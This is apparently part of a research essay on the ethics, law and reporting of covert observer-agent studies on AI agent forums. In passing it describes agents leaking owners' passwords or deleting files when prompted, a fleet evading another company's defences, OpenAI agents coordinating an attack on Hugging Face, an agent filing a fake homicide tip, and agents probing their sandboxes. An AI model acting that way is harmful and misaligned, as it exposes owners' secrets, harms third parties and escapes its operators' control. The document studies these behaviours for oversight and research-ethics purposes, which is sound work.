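Agents may also act on what they read. If an observer asks how other agents store their passwords, an agent may open its password file and paste the contents into the reply. A casual remark about clearing out old files could lead an agent to delete its owner's documents. Before using any message in public, researchers should test it on their own agents, on isolated machines with fake passwords and files.

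Telling participants afterwards is also difficult. An agent may have forgotten the exchange by its next session, so the researchers need to contact its owner. That requires the owner's X handle, which a careful study would avoid collecting. A reasonable compromise is to post a notice on the forum when the study ends, list the observer's account names, and delete the records of any agent whose owner asks.

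### Is it wrong to deceive an agent?

In Swarmchasers, Eicher and colleagues hid their identity when they offered a data service to the agents on Tencent's cloud. They truthfully advertised that an agent able to operate a computer would handle the requests, but they didn't disclose who was behind the service or why.

The investigators took some care. They asked one agent about its surroundings only "if you are willing", and told it to leave out keys, tokens, passwords and cookies. But one of the commands they asked it to run lists every program on the machine, and that list can include passwords typed into commands. Asking the agent to remove them leaves the decision to a system that was already acting in ways its operator did not intend. It would be safer not to request that kind of output.

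The agent's willingness to answer also didn't amount to consent from Tencent, because nothing suggests that Tencent had authorised the agent to describe its servers to strangers. The investigators still had a fairly good justification for asking, because the fleet was getting around another company's defences at the time and the public had an interest in knowing who was responsible. A researcher who is merely curious about ordinary assistants doesn't have that justification.

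Eicher and colleagues included considerations for people who interact with rogue agents in future, and they asked models for feedback. Consulting a model takes little effort and may catch a message that would alarm an agent or lead it to expose a secret. But the model has no more authority over the operator's data than the agent does. It may also react differently from the agents being contacted, especially when nobody knows which model they run on. It makes sense to use models to review draft messages, with people still responsible for approving the contact.

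Another reason to be honest with agents comes from Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a rough research note. It argues that humans would benefit if AI systems could trust an institution's honest offers, because the two sides could then trade where they might otherwise conflict. The note is about companies and models, but its argument partly applies to outside researchers. If offers of help often turn out to be disguised studies, agents will have reason to distrust real offers, including a researcher's warning that something is wrong. Accounts of these studies are public and may well end up in later models' training data.

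This argument depends on what people stand to gain, so it doesn't require a view on whether agents have feelings. Chen and colleagues likewise describe how agents behave without drawing conclusions about their nature.

A workable rule is that an observer may keep quiet about its purpose but may not lie about it. If another agent asks whether the observer is part of a study, the observer can decline to answer, but it can't say no. Declining will sometimes reveal the study. Researchers can reduce that risk by having the observer decline every question about its owner and purpose from the first day.

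### Platform terms, privacy law and the workplace

An observer has to comply with at least two sets of rules, those of the platform and those of the company that provides its model. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that OpenAI's usage policies require disclosure when people are interacting with an automated system. A researcher who runs a covert observer on an OpenAI model may therefore break that rule as soon as a human-run account replies.

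Breaking a website's terms is not necessarily a crime. *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) involved researchers who planned to create fake job-seeker accounts to test hiring sites for discrimination. A US federal court held that violating the sites' terms would not by itself breach the federal hacking law. A site can still ban researchers or sue them for breach of contract, and other countries have different laws.

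Whether breaking the terms is ethical depends partly on whom the study is about. Meta has an interest in what researchers find about how Moltbook's instruction page steers agents, so its refusal to allow such a study shouldn't settle the matter. Researchers have much less reason to break the terms if they are studying how agents talk to newcomers.

Data protection law applies whether or not the platform agrees. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including public information and information under a pseudonym that someone could link to a name. Researchers who get personal data from a source other than the person must normally inform that person. They can be exempt if informing the person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided they protect the data in other ways.

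The law is stricter about data on a person's health, religion, politics or sex life. One exception allows the use of such data if the person has "manifestly" made it public. If an agent posts its owner's diagnosis, the owner hasn't made it public themselves, so a researcher probably can't rely on that exception.

An observer's full log is the best evidence of what happened, but it also stores every secret an agent leaks. Researchers can encrypt the raw log, set an early date for deleting it, and use software to remove passwords, addresses and phone numbers from the copy they work with. They are responsible for the raw log until they delete it, and if it leaks they usually have 72 hours to notify the regulator.

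Inside a company, agents work for employees, so a record of what an agent did is also a record of what an employee asked for and when. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that Romania had failed to protect a man whose employer read his messages. The national courts had not established whether the employer had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go. German employers need the agreement of the works council, which represents the staff, before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. A company that wants to observe its employees' agents covertly should therefore expect to consult the staff first.

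Some monitoring doesn't need to be silent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a program that looks for AI agents that employees run on work computers without approval. It scans each computer every hour for signs such as connections to a model provider, and never reads the content of files or messages. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything. In tests on a single workstation, it detected all 12 synthetic agents in most runs, although only about one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently.

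Canale and Soulis cite a survey in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing that they used AI, and a notice might lead some of those people to hide their agents better. A notice that appears after the program has found something also does not replace consulting employees before the scanning begins.

### When an observer sees harm

A researcher who finds a working password in an agent's post knows about a danger that the owner may have missed. US law generally doesn't require a bystander to warn a stranger, but the ethical case for a warning is strong because it takes so little effort. When Wiz discovered Moltbook's open database, it told the company privately and published its findings only after Moltbook had secured the data, which took a matter of hours.

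Notifying whoever is responsible before publishing works when researchers know who that is and expect them to act. Otherwise, publishing may be the only way to warn anyone, though it also reveals the observation to the agents and their operator.

Keeping quiet about an incident can also do harm. A reader commenting on collusion.wiki's report argued that OpenAI's silence had made the episode on the German wiki worse, because researchers, politicians and the public could have reacted sooner. A company may have good reason to wait while it is still stopping an incident, since an early announcement could show others how to copy it. But if OpenAI had stopped its agents by early July, as the timing of their last posts suggests, that reason mostly no longer applied for the two months before the report came out.

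Covert observers face an extra temptation to stay silent, because a warning may reveal them and end the study. It is better to decide in advance what will count as serious enough:

- **A leaked password or key.** Tell the owner or the platform privately within hours. A public reply would draw attention to it.
- **An attack in progress.** Tell the target and, if the researchers can identify it, the company that provides the model.
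- **Danger to a person.** Contact the emergency services. The Straits Times mentions a fake homicide tip lodged by an Anthropic agent, and anyone who had watched the agent write it could have told the police that it was false.
- **Spam and insults.** Record them and do nothing.

These rules don't help if nobody reads the records in time. An observer may log a leaked password within four hours, but a researcher who reads the log on Fridays could be six days late. The logging software therefore needs to alert a person, who decides what to do. The observer shouldn't step in by itself, because it may have misread the situation, and a public accusation can spread quickly among agents, as one did in Microsoft's red-teaming exercise.

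### Less covert alternatives

| Design | Who knows about the study | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully covert observer | The researchers and their ethics committee | Agents treat it like any other newcomer | Nobody affected can object |
| Disclosure to the platform | The company as well | The company can stop a harmful study and check the observer against its logs | Operators still don't know, and the company can veto the study |
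| Labelled observer | Anyone who reads its profile | Agents and operators can avoid it | It may receive fewer or different messages |
| Operators' consent | The operators who take part | Researchers can see instructions and private logs | Volunteers may be unusual, and their agents talk to agents whose owners haven't agreed |
| Altered posts shown only to volunteers' agents | The operators who take part | Test messages don't reach anyone else | Researchers can't see how a message spreads |

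Telling the platform is clearly better than full secrecy, because at least one outside party can then intervene. But it protects the platform more than the operators, and Meta can't consent on behalf of a person whose private details appear in an agent's message.

A label has to disclose an account's research purpose, not just that the account is a bot. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, used two accounts to give small awards to Reddit users. One looked like an ordinary person's account, and the other introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Both profiles presented the awards as a way of contributing to the community. The second account was therefore labelled as a bot, but its research purpose stayed hidden.

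The study is still a useful contrast to the one in Zurich because Oda and colleagues kept the risk very low. They had ethics approval, avoided politics and mental health, filtered out posts on sensitive topics, and sent each person one short message with an award worth a dollar. The worst effect they found was that people who won a "lottery" award from the bot wrote somewhat less over the next 12 hours. That could be chance, because they made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made. People were also more likely to reply to the apparent human than to the bot, so labeling an account as a bot can reduce replies, at least when the subjects are people.

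Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Limits*, cite the r/changemyview case as a reason not to experiment on people without their consent. Their browser extension changes the text of Reddit posts on the volunteer's own screen and sends the volunteer's votes and comments to the researchers instead of to Reddit. In a test with 219 people, warning them that posts might be altered made no detectable difference to how authentic the posts seemed. The test used only two posts and could rule out only fairly large differences, but it gives some hope that researchers can tell people about a manipulation without spoiling the study.

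The same approach could work for agents. With an operator's consent, software between the agent and Moltbook could insert a test post into the agent's copy of the page, then hold back any reply. The researchers would also have to restrict the agent's other tools during the test, because otherwise it might believe the post and send an email about it.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which outsiders run experiments on a live open platform such as Bluesky, without the company's cooperation, by building their own feeds, apps and moderation services. Moltbook's feed belongs to Meta, but on an agent forum built like Bluesky, researchers could offer a feed that operators knowingly choose for their agents.

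Researchers who want to know what agents ask a newcomer in private could begin with a labelled observer and compare the messages it receives with logs from operators who have agreed to take part. If agents make much the same requests in both, a covert observer would add little. If agents are clearly more guarded with the labelled observer, the researchers will have some evidence that disclosure changes what agents ask. They could then ask an ethics committee to approve a short covert study in which they inform the platform and collect no owner handles.

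## How should such a study be reported and checked?

The people and agents in a covert study don't know they are being studied, so they can't later say whether the published account is right. The researchers therefore have to keep records that an outsider can inspect, and report enough detail for readers to work out what the observer could see, what it did and what is missing. A medical checklist for observational studies covers part of this, but a study that uses an observer agent needs several more items, mostly about the agent's conduct.

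### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

*On Being Sane in Insane Places* (Rosenhan, 1973) reported that eight healthy people were admitted to 12 American psychiatric hospitals after claiming to hear voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". They supposedly lied only about this symptom, their names and their jobs, and they behaved normally on the ward. According to the article, the staff never found any of them out.

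The journalist Susannah Cahalan compared the article with Rosenhan's private files and with hospital records for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019). Rosenhan had been the first pseudopatient himself, and his admission notes show that he claimed much more than hearing a few voices, as the law professor Steven Lubet describes in *The Virtue of Checking Documentation* (Social Science Space, 2020). He told the psychiatrist that he could pick up radio signals and hear other people's thoughts, that he put a copper pot on his head to block them, and that he had considered suicide. These claims gave the psychiatrist good reason to admit him, but the article mentions none of them.

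*Book Review*, Buchanan's peer-reviewed assessment of Cahalan's book, lists further problems. Rosenhan had dropped a ninth pseudopatient, Harry Lando, and explained in a note that Lando had given false details about his life. Lando had also found his hospital stay calming and supportive, which didn't fit the article's argument. An early draft included Lando's data and the final version left them out, but none of the numbers changed. Cahalan found no evidence that a second experiment in the article, in which staff tried to spot pseudopatients, ever took place. She could find only two of the eight people Rosenhan had recruited, Lando and one other.

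Failing to find six of Rosenhan's pseudopatients after more than forty years doesn't prove that he invented them. *Rosenhan revisited* (Scull, 2023) nevertheless calls the study a "successful scientific fraud" in its subtitle, and notes that other publications still cite the study hundreds of times a year. Rosenhan also had a cause to advance. According to Undark (2019), he regarded the hospital system as a "state-sponsored travesty".

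Readers could not have discovered any of this from the article, because Rosenhan had removed every clue to the hospitals' identities. This was a reasonable way to protect the staff, but it also meant that nobody could ask a hospital for its records. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer obtained the admission notes privately but did not publish them, and in 1975 he challenged Rosenhan to release his data. If Rosenhan had given the journal the list of hospitals in confidence, an editor could have checked his account without exposing anyone.

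The check eventually worked because the hospital had kept its own notes. Official records contain errors too, as some sociologists object, but Lubet points out that the admitting psychiatrist did not know he was part of a study and had no reason to exaggerate. For an observer agent, the nearest equivalent is a record kept by the platform or by an unrelated crawler.

### STROBE and the agent cohorts

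STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology) is a list of 22 items that a published study should cover, including how the researchers selected participants, how they measured each variable, what data are missing and who paid. Eighteen items are the same for every study, and the other four depend on whether the researchers followed a group over time (a cohort), compared people who have a disease with people who don't, or examined everyone at a single point in time. The list is meant to reduce incomplete reporting. *Strengthening the reporting of observational studies in epidemiology (STROBE) statement* (von Elm, Altman and colleagues, 2007) cites a survey in which 17 of 49 long-term stroke studies did not specify who was eligible to take part.

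STROBE is a guide to reporting only. Von Elm and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't prescribe study design and isn't a tool for judging quality. A report of a weak study can satisfy every item by describing the weaknesses clearly, and a dishonest report can satisfy every item if nobody compares its answers with the records.

In November 2026, Jiang and Colditz applied STROBE to AI agents in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*. They treat each agent as a member of a cohort, its language model as its genes and the number of tasks it has completed as its age. Their first cohort had 200 agents running on nine models. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks, for a total of 3,600 task runs. The instructions listed the files each task required. If an agent opened another file in the task folder, the researchers counted it as "curiosity". If it went beyond the folder, for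 instance by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked, they counted it as "probing".

Agents were curious in 23% of tasks and probed in 18%. Once an agent had been curious in a task, its odds of going on to probe were 1.96 times as high as those of an agent that had not (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). This estimate adjusts for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of the probing. But an agent may be more exploratory from the start of some tasks for unrelated reasons, and this may lead to both curiosity and probing. In that case, locking the extra files would prevent less of the probing.

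In the second cohort, 106 agents gave a wrong answer or none on 30% of 2,120 tasks. Agents that had more often examined the data before choosing a method on earlier tasks did slightly better on the next one. The odds of a wrong or missing answer were 18% lower for each standard deviation increase in how often they had done this (95% interval 2% to 33%).

The researchers ran both cohorts themselves in a standard test environment, and they say the findings do not show how deployed agents behave. Controlling the environment also made the reporting easier because no agent dropped out and no records were missing, which would be very unusual on a live platform.

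Jiang and Colditz include a completed STROBE checklist that marks all 22 items as "Addressed", but two entries contain notes about changes still to be made to the text. Another item calls for results both before and after statistical adjustment, but its entry lists only adjusted ones. A completed checklist is therefore best used as an index of where to look in the paper.

The study's check on labelling is more thorough than in most studies of agents. Fixed rules labelled each command, a language model then rated every task independently, and a person who couldn't see the rules' labels reviewed 50 random tasks. The person agreed with the rules every time. However, only about nine of those 50 tasks would include probing, and agreement on nine can't rule out that the rules miss a quarter of all probing cases. The language model's ratings make such a high error rate unlikely, since they matched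 the rules on 98.4% of tasks for probing. Giving the human reviewer extra examples of rare behaviours would still be better.

### A checklist for observer agents

STROBE has no item for what an observer said to those it observed or for ethics review. The checklist below adds both, along with several other items. Proposed items marked "New" have no direct counterpart in STROBE. The last column applies the checklist to the thirteen agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook for a week.

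| Item | What to report | Origin | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and denominator | Which agents the results describe, and the total behind each rate | STROBE | Their own thirteen agents; no number of posts or comments for each in the results |
| Vantage point | Where the records come from and what they can't show | STROBE, adapted | Moltbook's public API |
| Observer's set-up | Model, prompts, software versions, schedule and any changes | New | Nearly complete |
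| Messages sent | Every post, private message, vote and follow, with its time | New | A few sample posts |
| Disclosure | What the agents, operators and platform each knew, and when | New | No statement in the methods or limitations |
| Coverage | Share of agents, messages, channels and days within the observer's reach | New | No figure |
| Seeded events | How many the researchers planted and how many the observer found | New | None |
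| Labelling error | Misses and false alarms, as judged by people | STROBE, adapted | Word lists, with no reported check by human readers |
| Attribution | How the study tells agents, owners and scripts apart | New | Certain for their own agents, unknown for the accounts they met |
| Outages | Dates, causes and lost records | STROBE, adapted | Causes, but no dates or counts |
| Exclusions | What the researchers left out, under which rule, and whether it changes the result | STROBE, adapted | No statement |
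| Ethics review | The committee's decision and any later change of design | Existing ethics rules | No statement in the methods or limitations |
| Funding and control | Who paid, and who could alter the text | STROBE, extended | Two US National Science Foundation grants |

Wilson and colleagues report the set-up very well. They name the version of OpenClaw and print the prompts, the personality files and the shared checklist, so another team could run much the same agents again. Readers can also estimate how much of Moltbook each agent saw, which the study doesn't report. The checklist had the agent request the 25 newest posts in each session, so it could see at most 10,000 posts in 400 sessions. If Moltbook had about 20,400 new posts a day at the time, as the Observatory Archive suggests for March and April, each agent saw no more than about 7% of them.

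The records of what happened are less complete. At one session every 20 minutes, each agent should have completed 504 in a week, but each completed only about 400. Wilson and colleagues explain that server problems and rate limits interrupted some sessions, and that they restarted some by hand. A post also stayed invisible if the agent failed Moltbook's maths puzzle. They don't report how often each of these things happened to each agent.

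This affects the finding that the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 kept to a single community. Those agents may have favored a narrower range of topics, but an agent that makes fewer successful posts will also tend to appear in fewer communities. A count of successful posts per agent would help readers tell these explanations apart.

A full log of messages is also useful to other people. Each agent had a checklist that included finding three interesting posts and commenting. If every session had produced three comments, the thirteen agents would have added 15,600 to the forum in a week, though Moltbook's limits probably kept the number well below that. One of the published examples shows the Sonnet agent and the GPT agent replying to each other, so the output of one experimental condition became the input of another. With the log, someone could count these exchanges and repeat the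 analysis without them.

Labelling is a smaller problem. The list of phrases that count as disagreement includes "but", "however" and "actually", so a polite qualification scores the same as an objection. Reading a hundred examples would show how often this happens.

Wilson and colleagues measured only their own agents, so coverage and seeded events matter less than they would in a study of Moltbook's other members. Disclosure and ethics review matter in both kinds of study, because the agents wrote to strangers.

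### Six days at OpenAI

Even a complete report needs someone to compare it with the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much work this can take. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They studied the agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July to establish what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together.

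OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. It later explained that it had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A search like this finds the agents that took the most recognisable steps, but it may miss others that helped prepare the attack or passed on information.

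The investigators used the agents' own message board to estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts they had been given. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere between about 4% and 48%, but even at the upper end, the transcripts covered less than half of the activity. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%.

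METR had asked for broader data before the second visit but offered to go ahead without them if the report described the gap clearly. OpenAI chose that option because collecting more data would take substantial time. After the test, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the selection rule was simply that a transcript dated from 7 to 13 July, came from one of the two models known to be involved, and contained the message board's address.

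The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts and repeated the test with another 100 messages. They traced 99 to an agent in the set and 93 to the exact action that produced them. Nearly all the agents were therefore in the data, but many transcripts had gaps or ended early. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 86% to 97%.

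After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With the additional data, they could follow messages from writer to reader, and they found joint projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. If they had published the earlier draft, readers would have known that most of the activity was missing but not what it contained.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

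The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they know that someone outside OpenAI saw the missing material. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked them as paraphrases. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some decisions about the text, but it says it stands by its conclusions.

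The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They had far too much text to read, so agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had presented a misleading picture. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would reduce this risk.

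An observer study on Moltbook would be much easier to check. An outsider who knew the names of the observer's accounts could test whether the researchers' log of public messages is complete by taking 100 of those accounts' posts and comments from the public site and looking for each one in the log. Checking the private messages would require the platform's records or the cooperation of the agents' owners.

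### Who should see the data

Jiang and Colditz promise to release their full logs, tasks and code when the paper is published. They can do this safely because they ran all the agents themselves on synthetic data. An observer's log from a live platform is harder to release safely because it may contain other people's secrets.

The case for open data is still strong. Outsiders can find errors the original team missed, and they can ask new questions, as De Marzo and colleagues did when they used the public wiki records to study copying. If researchers alone decide who sees the data, they can also refuse critics access; Spitzer, for example, asked for Rosenhan's data and didn't get them.

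Nobody can recall a dataset once people have downloaded it. Removing account names gives little protection if the text is also public elsewhere, because a search for one unusual sentence will lead back to the account and often to its owner. A collection of messages that took control of agents would also be useful to an attacker, and an agent that reads the file might follow the instructions in it.

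Graded access is a reasonable compromise, with three levels:

- Anyone can download the protocol, the observer's prompts and code, the test results and the counts behind each rate. The observer's own messages belong here too, once the researchers have removed anything private that it quoted.
- Researchers who sign an agreement not to identify owners can use a copy of the other agents' messages without passwords and personal details.
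- An independent examiner can read the raw log on the researchers' own machines and publish how well it matches the report.

The investigation at OpenAI was a version of the third level. Its main weakness was that the organisation being examined decided what the examiners could see. For an academic study, a data archive or a university office could decide instead, following published rules and giving written reasons for any refusal.

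Deleting the raw log early protects the people whose secrets it contains, but it also limits later checks. Cahalan could investigate Rosenhan decades later only because his files and the hospital's notes had survived. The examiner should see the log before its deletion date, and preferably before the study is published.

Researchers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the log on the day the study ends. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file does. The examiner can then confirm that the log hasn't changed since that day. A hash can't show that the log was accurate. Checking that requires a record the researchers didn't write, such as Moltbook's server logs, which the platform could provide if it knows about the study.
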